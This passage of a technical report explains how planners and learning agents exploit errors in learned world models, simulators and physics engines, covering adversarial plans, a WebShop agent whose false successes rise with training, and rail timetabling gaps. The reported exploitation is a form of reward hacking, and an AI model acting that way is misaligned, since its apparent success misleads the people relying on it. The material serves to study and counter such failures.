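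In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters in the model from shooting at all. When a fireball did begin to form, certain movements made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received the network's memory as an input, which they compare to access to a game engine's internal state. The controller could therefore learn movements that pushed this memory into a convenient state.

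To counter this, the researchers made the model more random. The network predicts a probability distribution over next frames, and a parameter called the temperature controls how widely the model samples from it. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely continuation. At a high temperature, fireballs fly less predictably and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. The researchers trained a controller at each of five temperatures, then played 100 real games with each. The figures after the ± sign show how much the scores varied.

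| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random movement | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10 (the first row), the monsters in the model never shoot, whatever the agent does. Almost every policy therefore gets the top score, so training can't pick out the better ones, and the resulting controller does no better in the game than random movement. This explains the result more simply than exploitation does, although the row looks like the most extreme case of it. In the previous section's terms, the model is close to trivial, since it can't rank a bad policy above a good one but is also no help in finding a good one.

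At a temperature of 1.00, the controller does learn to dodge, but it scores about a quarter less in the game than in the model. At 1.15, the model is harder than the game, and the controller survives longer in the game than in the model. But the score in the model falls steadily as the temperature rises, so finding that 1.15 was the best setting required testing controllers in the real game.

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, studied a published world model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Policies train inside the model on 100 predicted steps at a time, or two seconds of motion. Singh trained policies in 33 versions of the model and tested them in a separate, hand-built physics simulator. Every version that Singh had trained from scratch produced policies that fell over or stood still. The released model produced policies that walked, even though one of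 the versions trained from scratch was more accurate at predicting the test physics one step ahead. The recording released with the model contains 200 seconds of walking and no falls, so a model trained only on that recording has no examples of falling to learn from. Singh didn't use a real robot, so the audit shows that the policies failed outside their model but doesn't show how they would perform on hardware.

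### Longer searches, worse plans

These experiments test finished controllers. Tian and colleagues, whose agent planned a path through a wall, looked at what happens during a single search. They used DINO-WM on 148 problems from Wall, the two-room task in that example. They used LeWorldModel on 200 problems each from TwoRoom, a similar task, and Cube, in which a robot arm has to move a cube to a target. Both models predict one state per block of five actions, and each plan again has five blocks.

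After each of the 30 rounds of the cross-entropy method, the researchers reset the environment to its starting state and executed the current plan from beginning to end. They recorded two costs. The predicted cost measures how far from the goal the model predicts the plan will end. The true cost applies the same formula to the frame the plan actually reaches.

On Wall, the success rate climbed to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and to 0.28 when the search ran for 60. The drop was much smaller on the other two tasks, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom. The predicted cost kept falling, and across the three tasks the search cut it by a factor of 30 to 200, but the true cost reached a minimum early and then rose.

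Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from a given round of the search on Wall and compared their predicted and true costs. In round 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. In round 20, only 44% did. The rest was model error, so by round 20 the planner was selecting more for error than for lower true cost.

A bad cost function can't explain the widening gap, because both costs use the same formula, but it can explain other failures. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) replaced the learned predictor in TwoRoom with a perfect one, and the planner still failed on 16 problems. Along the straight line from where the agent stopped to the goal, the cost rises at first and falls only near the goal, so the planner keeps the agent where it is. With the less accurate learned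 predictor, the planner solved 11 of those 16. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* found that beyond about 120 units from the goal, the usual cost decreases with distance, so moving away can lower the cost. A failed plan is therefore evidence of model exploitation only if the model also predicted that the plan would succeed.

### The adversarial rate

Tian and colleagues turn their experiment into a general test by measuring the adversarial rate. This is the share of problems on which a planner's final plan fails, among those it solves in at least one round. On Wall, the search found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems, but the final plan failed on 64 of those 122, a rate of 52%. The rate was 16% on Cube and 7% on TwoRoom.

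They applied the test to thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. These included a third released model, JEPA-WM, and a second planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which shifts its distribution towards a weighted average of the samples. The rates ranged from 0% to 68%. Seven combinations had rates of 14% or more, and the other six had at most 8%. These seven include both planners and all three models. The rate also depended heavily on the task. With the same planner, DINO-WM lost half of the solved problems on Wall and none on two other tasks.

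The adversarial rate probably includes some failures unrelated to exploitation. On Wall, 82% of the problems had a working plan in some round, but no single round had working plans for more than 56%. Many plans must therefore have reached the goal in one round and missed it in another, even before the overall success rate began to fall. A planner would also have a positive adversarial rate if its plans simply ended just inside the target area in some rounds and just outside it in others.

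The researchers report that they could compare the two plans on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems, and that in every case the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier successful one. Each such pair is a value inversion. But predicted cost falls for most of the search, so a later plan will usually have a lower predicted cost, whatever the reason it fails. The sustained drop in success after round 11 is better evidence, as is the repair of the training data described below.

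Some adversarial plans contain actions larger than any in the training data. Clipping every action to the range in that data had mixed results. On Wall, it raised success from 0.39 to 0.52 and cut the adversarial rate to 37%. On TwoRoom, it cut the adversarial rate from 7% to 1% but also lowered success from 0.77 to 0.70. On Cube, where only 3% of the actions were out of range, the adversarial rate stayed at 16%. The adversarial plans there combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts, so limits on single actions cannot exclude them.

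### Why the model's own predictions give no warning

If adversarial plans scored as unusual under the model, a filter could reject them. On problems that the search had solved in an earlier round, Tian and colleagues tested how well several scores separate later plans that still work from those that no longer do. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen working one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

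| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of planned actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The two scores in the last rows use the planned actions, and the others use only the prediction. The prediction is uninformative because the planner searches for actions whose predicted end state resembles the goal, which is an ordinary frame. The predicted end state therefore looks normal even when the actions don't lead to it. It was as close to the training data as a real frame would be for all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall and for 95% of those on Cube.

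In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the same thing with another world model and a gradient-based planner. They used AntMaze, a task in which a simulated robot has to find its way through a maze. From each of 300 saved states, they executed eight candidate plans and checked whether the model had ranked them correctly. For action sequences taken from recorded data, the correlation between predicted and real error was 0.41, and the model's top-ranked plan was the best of the eight 27% of the time. For plans that were each the best result of a long gradient search, the correlation was −0.03, and the top-ranked plan was the best 12% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

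The network was useful for judging recorded sequences but useless for judging plans from its own search. This may be partly because the eight optimized plans, having all won a search, differed less in reality than the eight recorded sequences, which would make them harder for any model to rank. But the model also underestimated the final error of the optimized plans by 17.4 on average, compared with 1.9 for the recorded ones, and that difference doesn't depend on ranking.

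### A labelling error behind the failures on Wall

Tian and colleagues traced the high adversarial rate on Wall to a mistake in the released training data. The data pair each image with the agent's position, but the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images and only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent. When it predicts a move of five units, the agent moves ten. The adversarial plans exploit this error with actions that are too large.

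The validation loss, the model's error on data held back from training, was normal. This is unsurprising because the held-out data came from the same source and contained the same wrong positions.

To test the explanation, the researchers fine-tuned the model, that is, trained it further, on corrected positions. They then ran the same cross-entropy search.

| Model | Success rate | Adversarial rate |
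|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.39 | 52% |
| Fine-tuned on positions corrected with the simulator | 0.82 | 5% |
| Fine-tuned on positions read from the images | 0.85 | 3% |

Further training alone did not have this effect. On a set of 50 problems, the success rate was 0.42 after fine-tuning on the original labels and 0.84 after fine-tuning on corrected ones. Removing one known error from the model removed almost all of the adversarial plans, which is the clearest causal evidence in the study.

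The most dramatic result depends on a faulty dataset, so the 52% figure is weak evidence of how often planners fail with clean data. The researchers did not trace the cause on the other tasks. The cross-entropy planner lost 16% of its solved problems on Cube and 47% on Reacher, a task with a jointed arm.

Improving a model's accuracy doesn't always lower its adversarial rate. The released TwoRoom model had poorly estimated normalization statistics, which are used to rescale signals inside the network. Re-estimating them cut the validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

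### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues also propose a repair that leaves the world model unchanged. Predicted states can look normal even when the planned actions would not lead to them, so the repair checks the states against the actions. They train a small inverse-dynamics network on real recorded transitions to estimate which action leads from one state to the next. During planning, they apply it to the predicted states of every candidate plan and compare its estimates with the planned actions. The method is called the round-trip check because it goes from planned actions to predicted states and back to actions.

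Many different sequences of actions can connect the same two states. For example, five movements along a line could be 2, 0, 1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Both sequences add up to 4 and leave the agent in the same place, so it is impossible to tell from the start and end states which one the agent took. The network therefore estimates only the sum. On TwoRoom, its estimates explained 96% of the variation in these sums, whereas a network that estimated the individual movements did no better than guessing their average.

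Let $\hat c(a)$ be the predicted cost of plan $a$, $\hat z_t$ the predicted state before block $t$, $s(a_t)$ the sum of the planned actions in that block, and $g$ the inverse-dynamics network. With $H$ blocks, the mismatch and the new cost are

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\|\,g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\,\big\|^2, \qquad \tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a).$$

The method automatically adjusts the weight $\lambda$ in each round so that the penalty and the predicted cost vary on comparable scales. The researchers still had to set one multiplier, which they chose using about 50 separate problems per task.

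In an invented example, an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 1 and a mismatch of 25, and a working plan has a predicted cost of 3 and a mismatch of 4. Without the check, the planner selects the adversarial plan. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty raises the costs to $1 + 5 = 6$ and $3 + 0.8 = 3.8$, so the planner selects the working plan. The check can work without reliably identifying adversarial plans, as long as it penalizes them more than the working alternatives by enough to outweigh their lower predicted cost.

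The next table lists all thirteen combinations from the highest adversarial rate to the lowest. Success rates are for a single search without replanning. CEM is the cross-entropy method.

| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
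| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
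| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Success rose in all seven combinations with a high adversarial rate, and the gain was statistically significant in five. On Wall, the check cut the cross-entropy planner's adversarial rate from 52% to 10% without correcting any labels. In round 20, 80% of a difference in predicted cost now carried over to the true cost, compared with 44% before. The check also takes little computing time. Its network trains in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 for Cube, and the check lengthens planning by 0.2% and 3.1%, respectively.

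Where the adversarial rate was low, the check did not significantly improve success and often lowered it. The largest drop was on Push-T with JEPA-WM, where success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Even when there are few adversarial plans to avoid, the penalty can still steer the search away from good ones. Tian and colleagues therefore advise measuring the adversarial rate first, for which about 50 problems are enough. This requires an environment, such as a simulated maze, that can be reset repeatedly to the same starting state and where a failed plan does no harm. A railway in daily service does not meet these conditions.

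The gain on Reacher was small despite an adversarial rate of 47%. The check relies on the assumption that the effect of a block of actions depends only on their sum. This fits movements that add up, but the planned actions in Reacher are joint torques, for which the assumption doesn't hold.

Simpler remedies were less effective. Stopping the search at its best round gave 0.56 on Wall, and tripling the number of candidates gave 0.45. Penalizing disagreement among several world models gave 0.61. The version of the check used in ACID, an earlier method that compares single actions instead of sums, gave 0.64.

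The inverse-dynamics network is itself a learned model, so a long enough search might find its errors too. This may have happened on Wall, where doubling the search from 30 to 60 rounds with the check in place lowered success from 0.76 to 0.65. The longer search made little difference on Cube and TwoRoom.

### What short horizons and replanning explain

Some planners show only a small gap between prediction and outcome. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes a planner that starts from a trained policy. The policy proposes five action sequences, the planner improves each one with a single gradient step through the world model, and the agent executes the first action of the best sequence before planning again. In one experiment, on Acrobot Swingup, a controller has to swing up a two-link pendulum. Predicted and actual returns differed little over three training runs with ten test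 episodes each. Spieler and Behnke conclude that the policy may not be exploiting the model, and suggest that the short planning horizon and constant replanning are the reasons.

This is a single task, which the planner had not mastered. The same version earned an average return of 147 out of a possible 1,000. An accurate forecast of a low return doesn't show what would happen if the planner searched harder for a high one.

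The short horizon is probably not the main reason. This version of Dream-MPC looks 15 predicted steps ahead, each covering two steps of the environment, for a total of 30. The planners that Tian and colleagues tested look only five predicted steps ahead, or 25 actions, and some failed on more than half of the problems they had previously solved. Liu and colleagues compared predicted and real errors over windows of ten movements or fewer. The real error at the end of the window fell from 25.3 to 23.0 during the first 10 gradient steps of a search, and was 23.4 after 90 steps. Meanwhile, the predicted error kept falling, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

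The two planners differ far more in how much they search than in how far ahead they plan. Dream-MPC makes 75 one-step predictions for each decision, while one search by the cross-entropy planner on Wall makes 45,000, five for each of its 9,000 candidates. With only five candidates and one gradient step, Dream-MPC stays close to what its policy would have done and has few chances to find a large error in its world model.

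Results from Liu and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained a generator on recorded data to propose plans for a given goal, then used the world model to choose the best of 100 proposals without changing any of them. The chosen plans had a real error of 20.2, lower than the gradient search achieved at any point they tested. Spieler and Behnke also found that more gradient steps or a longer horizon made their planner worse in some environments, possibly because the model was inaccurate.

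Dream-MPC also has the advantage that its world model keeps learning from episodes the planner produces, while the models on Wall, Cube and TwoRoom stay fixed. The experiment on Acrobot Swingup doesn't separate these explanations.

Tian and colleagues measured replanning directly. Each agent could execute two plans, and it observed the result of the first before searching for the second.

| Task | One search, 30 rounds | With replanning | With replanning and check |
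|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Cube | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Replanning explains only part of the jump in success on Wall, because the standard procedure for that task also stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans begin to deteriorate. The first of these shorter searches solved 0.54 of the problems. The second plan brought the total to 0.88, so the check could add almost nothing. On Cube, replanning raised success by only 0.06, and the check added another 0.11.

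Replanning does not correct systematic errors in the model, so if the model predicts the cube's motion incorrectly, the next search can fail too. Replanning helps most when a failed attempt leaves the agent closer to the goal or in a place where the model is more accurate. A planner that replans can therefore have a high success rate even if its individual searches often fail.

### Shopping in a simulated store

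Developers now also train language-model agents in environments that another language model simulates. The simulator takes in what the agent has done so far and generates the next web page or tool output. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares such a simulator with the environment it imitates, WebShop. WebShop is a mock online store with 1,000 products, where the agent has to find and buy an item that meets a customer's requirements. The simulator, a language model with seven billion parameters, predicts each page and, at the end, whether the purchase was correct. During training, the agent attempts every task eight times, and the training method reinforces the attempts that score above the average of the eight.

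After 120 updates in the simulator, the agent solved 51.5% of 200 test tasks in the actual WebShop program. An agent trained in WebShop from the start solved 65.0%. After 150 updates, the figures were 56.5% and 63.5%. The simulator was useful, but training in it gave worse results than training in WebShop.

To find out how often the simulator was wrong, the researchers saved the agent at several stages of training. Each saved version made 1,024 attempts at the same 128 tasks in the simulator, and the researchers replayed every recorded action in the actual program.

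| Updates in the simulator | False successes | False failures |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37 | 8 |
| 60 | 118 | 11 |
| 75 | 131 | 12 |

A false success is a purchase that the simulator accepts but the actual program does not. Between updates 30 and 60, false successes rose by a factor of 3.2. The simulator did not change during training, so the increase must come from the agent's behaviour. Some increase would be expected as the agent learns to complete more purchases, because each one could be a false success. But the agent's real success rate on the separate test tasks rose by a factor of only 1.6 over the same period, and false failures hardly changed. Both results are expected when optimization selects for errors that favour the agent.

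Most of the simulator's mistakes did not affect the outcome. In another sample of 512 attempts, replaying the actions led to pages with different clickable options in 456 cases, but the verdict on the purchase changed in only 11. The number of wrong pages would therefore be a poor measure of how far an agent can exploit the simulator.

Mao and colleagues also tested which errors in the verdicts harm the agent. They continued training from update 75 and corrected the verdicts for a random half of the tasks in each update. In these runs the simulator worked from the true history of pages. With no corrections, the agent ended at 45.0% on the test tasks. Correcting only false failures gave 52.5%, correcting only false successes 60.5%, and correcting both 55.0%. If each correction helps by itself, correcting both should have given the highest score, so chance probably accounts for several points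 in single training runs like these.

The balance of errors differs between environments. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, Mao and colleagues counted 97 false failures and 45 false successes. Training in a simulator sometimes works better than training in the real environment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, cites a system whose agents did better on office tasks after simulated training, perhaps because the simulator gave more consistent feedback. In WebShop, one agent trained for 30 updates in the actual program, and then on a random half of the tasks there and the rest in the simulator. It reached 68.5%, more than agents trained in either environment alone.

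## Constraints left out of hand-written simulators

A search can exploit constraints that programmers left out of a physics engine or a rail simulator, just as it can exploit errors in a learned model. These omissions are easier to repair than a learned model's errors, but programmers often learn of them only after a search has found them.

### Free energy in physics engines

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms score a population of candidate designs, often in a simulation, and build the next generation from altered copies of the best ones. Like the cross-entropy method, they need only a score from the model.

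In one account, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and rewarded them for swimming. His simulator computed their motion in small time steps using Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant within each step. This works for ordinary movements, but errors build up when something moves fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

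A weight on a spring shows where such free energy can come from. If nothing slows the weight down, its energy $E$ should stay constant. With Euler's method, a time step $h$ and an oscillation frequency $\omega$ (in radians per second), the energy after each step is instead

$$E_{n+1} = (1 + \omega^2 h^2)\,E_n.$$

The energy of a slow oscillation with $\omega h = 0.01$ grows by 0.01% per step, which is too little to notice. For a fast one with $\omega h = 0.5$, it grows by 25% per step and more than ninefold in ten steps. A programmer who tests the simulator on slow movements will find it accurate, but a search that rewards speed is likely to settle on fast ones, where the error is large.

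Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used shorter time steps for robots with more cells, which it estimated to be less stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, so the time steps were long enough for their lowest cells to sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The physics engine then pushed the cells out again, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. To prevent this, the researchers had to increase the damping on contact with the ground, set a larger minimum body size and adjust the calculation of the time step.

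In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so its value rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score to one of the worst possible plans. In reality, that force would have been disastrous.

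Fixing one such error may expose another. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model the physicists had carefully vetted. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists ruled that out, the search found another very low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

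In other accounts in the collection, the objective was wrong. Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, and they grew tall and fell over. This is reward hacking, and a better physics engine would not have prevented it, because a real tower would have fallen the same way.

Lehman and colleagues chose their accounts from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often such failures happen. Nobody built the twitching swimmers or the aircraft brake, but it follows from physics that they would fail in reality.

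In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in simulation and then ran them on the real robot. The match between simulated and real behaviour depended on the amount of random noise in the simulation, and was very good when the noise was realistic. Randomized simulators build on this idea. Mismatches between simulation and reality persist with more complex machines. In *ASAP* (2025), He, Gao and colleagues trained a humanoid robot's movements in simulation, then used recordings of the real robot to learn a correction for the simulator. Retraining with this correction reduced the errors in the robot's movements. But a controller that transfers poorly has not necessarily exploited its simulator, since it can also fail because the simulator is wrong about ordinary movements.

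### Macroscopic and microscopic rail models

Rail models come in two levels of detail. *Critical assessment and benchmarking of train timetabling methods* (Stergidou, Panou and Tzieropoulos, 2013) describes a macroscopic model as a graph with stations as nodes and tracks as links, which uses average movements for each group of trains. A microscopic model reproduces the infrastructure and train operations in detail. The timetable with two trains and one transfer is macroscopic, so its headways are fixed minimum gaps between trains.

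On a conventional railway, signals keep trains apart by dividing the track into block sections, and only one train may be in a section at a time. The section is unavailable to other trains for longer than the train spends running through it, and this whole period is called the blocking time. The route has to be set in advance, and the driver needs to see a clear signal early enough to have no reason to brake. The last carriage then has to leave the section before the signalling system can release it.

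In this invented example, 200-metre trains run at 120 km/h, or 2 km a minute, through a 6 km block section. A warning signal stands 1 km before the section.

| Part of the blocking time | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Setting the route and reading the signal | 0.3 |
| Running from the warning signal to the section | 0.5 |
| Running through the section | 3.0 |
| Clearing the section with the whole train | 0.1 |
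| Releasing the section | 0.1 |
| Total | 4.0 |

Suppose the macroscopic model requires a three-minute gap and the timetable uses exactly that. Train 1 enters the section at 8:10:00 and blocks it from 8:09:12 to 8:13:12. Train 2 follows three minutes later and needs the section from 8:12:12. The blocking times overlap by a minute, so the driver of train 2 sees a warning and brakes.

The timetable has no conflicts in the macroscopic model because every gap meets the minimum, but it is infeasible in the microscopic model. The macroscopic model allows 20 trains an hour on this line, or one every three minutes, but the signals allow only 15, or one every four minutes. If ten trains are scheduled three minutes apart, each has to wait for the one in front, and the tenth is at least nine minutes late even without any disruption. An optimizer that maximizes the number of trains in the macroscopic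 model will still schedule 20 an hour.

Planners can avoid this by setting the gap to four minutes, but no single number suits the whole network. With everything else unchanged, a 2 km section has a blocking time of two minutes, so a four-minute gap would waste half its capacity.

A macroscopic model may treat a station as a single point or count only its platforms. It then allows two trains from different lines to arrive at different platforms in the same minute, even if both have to cross the same switch. Adjusting the gap between trains on the same track doesn't help, because the model has no constraint linking these two trains. Planners find such conflicts when they check the switches and signals afterwards, and return them for another search.

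### What simulators do with trains that cannot move

A microscopic simulator can also drop constraints, sometimes deliberately. Trains may block one another so that none can move, and in a simulation of a whole country, traffic would soon stop if nothing resolved these deadlocks.

*GROSS* (Penell and Dailisan, 2026) simulates passenger rail traffic throughout Germany, with 35,925 trips in a day. The network comes from open map data and the trips from published timetables. The simulation runs on SUMO, an open-source program used mainly for road traffic. When a vehicle has been blocked for too long, SUMO teleports it, removing it and reinserting it further along its route. This is a minor distortion in road traffic, but on a railway, as Penell and Dailisan point out, it lets a train bypass the limits on capacity. They set the waiting time before a teleport to 30 minutes in general and five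 minutes for deadlocks.

The next table shows how many teleports occur per train with the standard SUMO tools and with GROSS, which matches trains to tracks and platforms more carefully.

| Region | Standard tools | GROSS |
|---|---|---|
| Bavaria | 1.015 | 0.583 |
| Brandenburg and Berlin | 0.736 | 0.045 |
| Lower Saxony and Bremen | 0.764 | 0.017 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 0.922 | 0.012 |
| Germany | 0.991 | 0.219 |

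Better routing removed most of the teleports, so most of the deadlocks came from bad input data rather than the timetable. But the remaining 0.219 teleports per train add up to almost 7,900 in a simulated day.

GROSS also removes a train when any of its stops is missing from the simulated network, often because of a labelling error in the map. This affects about 16% of trips. The simulator takes the train out at the previous stop and reinserts it at the next one after the scheduled travel time, keeping any delay it already had. In between, the train occupies no track, so it cannot delay other trains or be delayed by them.

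Penell and Dailisan simulate an existing timetable rather than optimize one, and they report no case of a planner exploiting teleports, but a planner could. Suppose two trains are waiting at opposite ends of a single-track line that takes 20 minutes to cross. In reality, one has to wait about 20 minutes while the other crosses. If both set off at once in the simulator, they meet in the middle after ten minutes and stand there for five. The simulator then teleports one of them out of the way, and both continue. The total delay is about ten minutes instead of 20, so an optimizer that minimizes delay would choose the head-on meeting. On a real line, one of the trains would have to back up. The scenario is plausible because Penell and Dailisan report that the simulated signals on some single-track sections do admit trains from both ends.

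A safeguard that rejected every timetable causing a teleport would reject Germany's published timetable, which causes thousands of them in this simulation even though trains actually run to it. The safeguard would be more practical in North Rhine-Westphalia, where there are only about 75 teleports a day, few enough for someone to inspect each one.

GROSS also leaves out things that reduce delays on the real railway. It has no dispatchers to decide which train goes first, and it can't send a train to another platform when the planned one is occupied. Trains that run coupled together in reality run separately in the simulation and compete for the same track. Partly for these reasons, GROSS produces more long delays than the operator Deutsche Bahn records. In the simulation, around 21% of regional trains in Bavaria were more than an hour late. An optimizer using GROSS would therefore avoid some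 timetables that real dispatchers could run without difficulty, much as it does when a minimum gap is too large.

Flatland, a simulator that the Swiss Federal Railways helped develop for training dispatching agents, treats deadlocks more strictly. *Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues, 2020) describes its rail network as a grid of cells, each with room for one train. At every time step, an agent decides whether its train continues, turns at a switch or stops. Trains also break down at random. Deadlocked trains stay where they are until the end of the episode, so agents can't profit from causing a deadlock.

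But the 2020 version of Flatland leaves out much of what a dispatcher has to deal with, including signals, braking distances, passengers and crews. In the standard setting, a train also disappears from the grid when it reaches its destination, so an agent could send one train after another to the same station without needing a free platform. An agent that succeeds in Flatland can probably coordinate many trains on shared track, but its plan might not fit a real station.

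### Britain's timetable of May 2018

Rail plans also fail outside simulators. On 20 May 2018, Britain's railways introduced their largest-ever revision of the national timetable, which changed 46% of train times. In the weeks that followed, up to 310 scheduled trains failed to run each weekday on the network of Northern, an operator in the north of England, and up to 470 on that of Govia Thameslink Railway (GTR), which serves London and the south-east. The rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, investigated the causes in its *Independent Inquiry into the Timetable Disruption in May 2018* (2018).

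An operator's plan starts with the timetable. The operator next decides which trainset runs each service. It then draws up crew diagrams, each describing a day's work for a driver or conductor, and finally rosters, which assign people to diagrams. Drivers may work only on routes and trains they have been trained for. In 2018, the plan depended on several things that were not in the timetable.

| What the plan depended on | Expected | Actual |
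|---|---|---|
| Electrified line through Bolton | By May 2018 | Postponed to December 2018 |
| Northern's time to prepare the timetable | 40 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Closure of the line from Blackpool to Preston | 19 weeks | 22 weeks |
| GTR's time between receiving the timetable and running it | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Drivers needed on GTR's Thameslink and Great Northern routes | 854 | 930 |

Northern had planned to run electric trains through Bolton. Engineers tried to catch up on the delayed electrification over Christmas 2017 but completed only 75% of the planned foundations. In early January, the responsible board postponed the project, and Northern had to rebuild almost its whole timetable around its diesel trains. It found 47 diesel vehicles, mainly by giving up planned improvements and taking vehicles from other depots, which left few in reserve.

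A closure on another line then overran by three weeks, which caused a shortage of trained drivers. Northern's rules required retraining when drivers had been away from a route for a period approaching six months. Northern judged that 22 weeks met this threshold, though the planned 19 weeks had not. As a result, 450 drivers needed three days of training each, or 1,350 days in total. The switch to diesel trains through Bolton added another 310 days. When the new timetable began, 1,450 days of training were still outstanding.

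Northern also ran out of time to complete its crew diagrams and agree them with the unions. At three large depots, managers had to return to the old rosters and match drivers to trains hour by hour, which affected about 700 drivers and 2,300 trains a day. Northern maintained that it employed enough drivers, but in the wrong places.

GTR's trouble began when the government agreed, to reduce risk, to run 18 trains an hour through central London at first instead of 20. Deleting two trains an hour from the existing timetable left some stations with unacceptably long gaps between trains, and GTR had to rewrite much of the timetable. Everyone involved had assumed that planners could simply delete the trains. That is correct in a model of track capacity, since removing a train never creates a conflict.

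These failures fit the idea of a relaxation. A timetable can satisfy every track constraint and still be impossible to run because too few drivers know the route. The late electrification is closer to a disturbance left out of the model. Network Rail, which owns the tracks and compiles the national timetable, had no alternative timetable ready in case the work overran. Its timetabling unit argued that neither it nor the operators had the staff to prepare one.

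The railway case differs from that of AI planners in the role of optimization. The Office of Rail and Road found no evidence that timetabling technology was a primary cause, and it describes no search that favoured a timetable because of an error in a model. If anything, there was too little optimization, since both operators put crew diagrams into service that they had not had time to optimize. GTR expected to have up to 870 drivers available, which was more than the 854 it had estimated it would need but 60 fewer than the unoptimized diagrams required.

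GTR later calculated that, with more time, it could have produced diagrams that its drivers could cover. The inquiry could not verify this or say whether the service would then have been reliable, and the Department for Transport believed that GTR would not have been ready in any case. If GTR's calculation is right, a longer search would have made the plan feasible, whereas in the two-room experiment by Tian and colleagues it made plans fail. The difference is that crew planners use a model that includes the number of drivers and their working hours, while the agent's planner used a model that was wrong about how far each action would move the agent.

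The estimate of 854 drivers resembles a prediction from a simplified model. GTR based it on professional judgment, because computing full crew diagrams for every change to the timetable would have taken too long. GTR assumed there would be time to optimize the diagrams, as there had been for earlier timetables. But nobody had compared many timetables and picked the one with the lowest estimate, so the optimizer's curse doesn't explain the error. GTR had applied a rule of thumb to a much larger change than the ones the rule was based on.

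The Office of Rail and Road's *Inquiry into May 2018 network disruption* found that Network Rail, the two operators, the Department for Transport and the regulator itself had all made mistakes. It also found that nobody was clearly responsible for risks that ran across the whole system. The inquiry relied on information that the companies and the government volunteered, and the regulator was examining events in which it had played a part.

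Each organization could check its own part of the plan, but the combined plan got its first full test when passengers were already using it. On 9 May, Northern still expected to run a full service. GTR had discovered its driver shortage on 20 April, when it replaced its estimate with complete crew diagrams. It then had a month left, which was too short to train drivers from other companies or routes. GTR's chief executive later told Parliament that the company did not recognize how serious the problem was until the last week.

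## How delays spread through a tightly optimized timetable

In May 2018, train operators in Britain lacked the drivers to run their new timetable. But a timetable can run badly even with enough tracks, trains and drivers, because one late train makes others late. How far a delay spreads depends on how much slack the timetable has and where it is.

### Why optimization removes slack

The best solution to the linear program for two trains had no slack, because slack adds travel time and has no benefit in a model without disturbances. Kroon and colleagues point out that longer running times also keep tracks occupied for longer and require more trains and staff.

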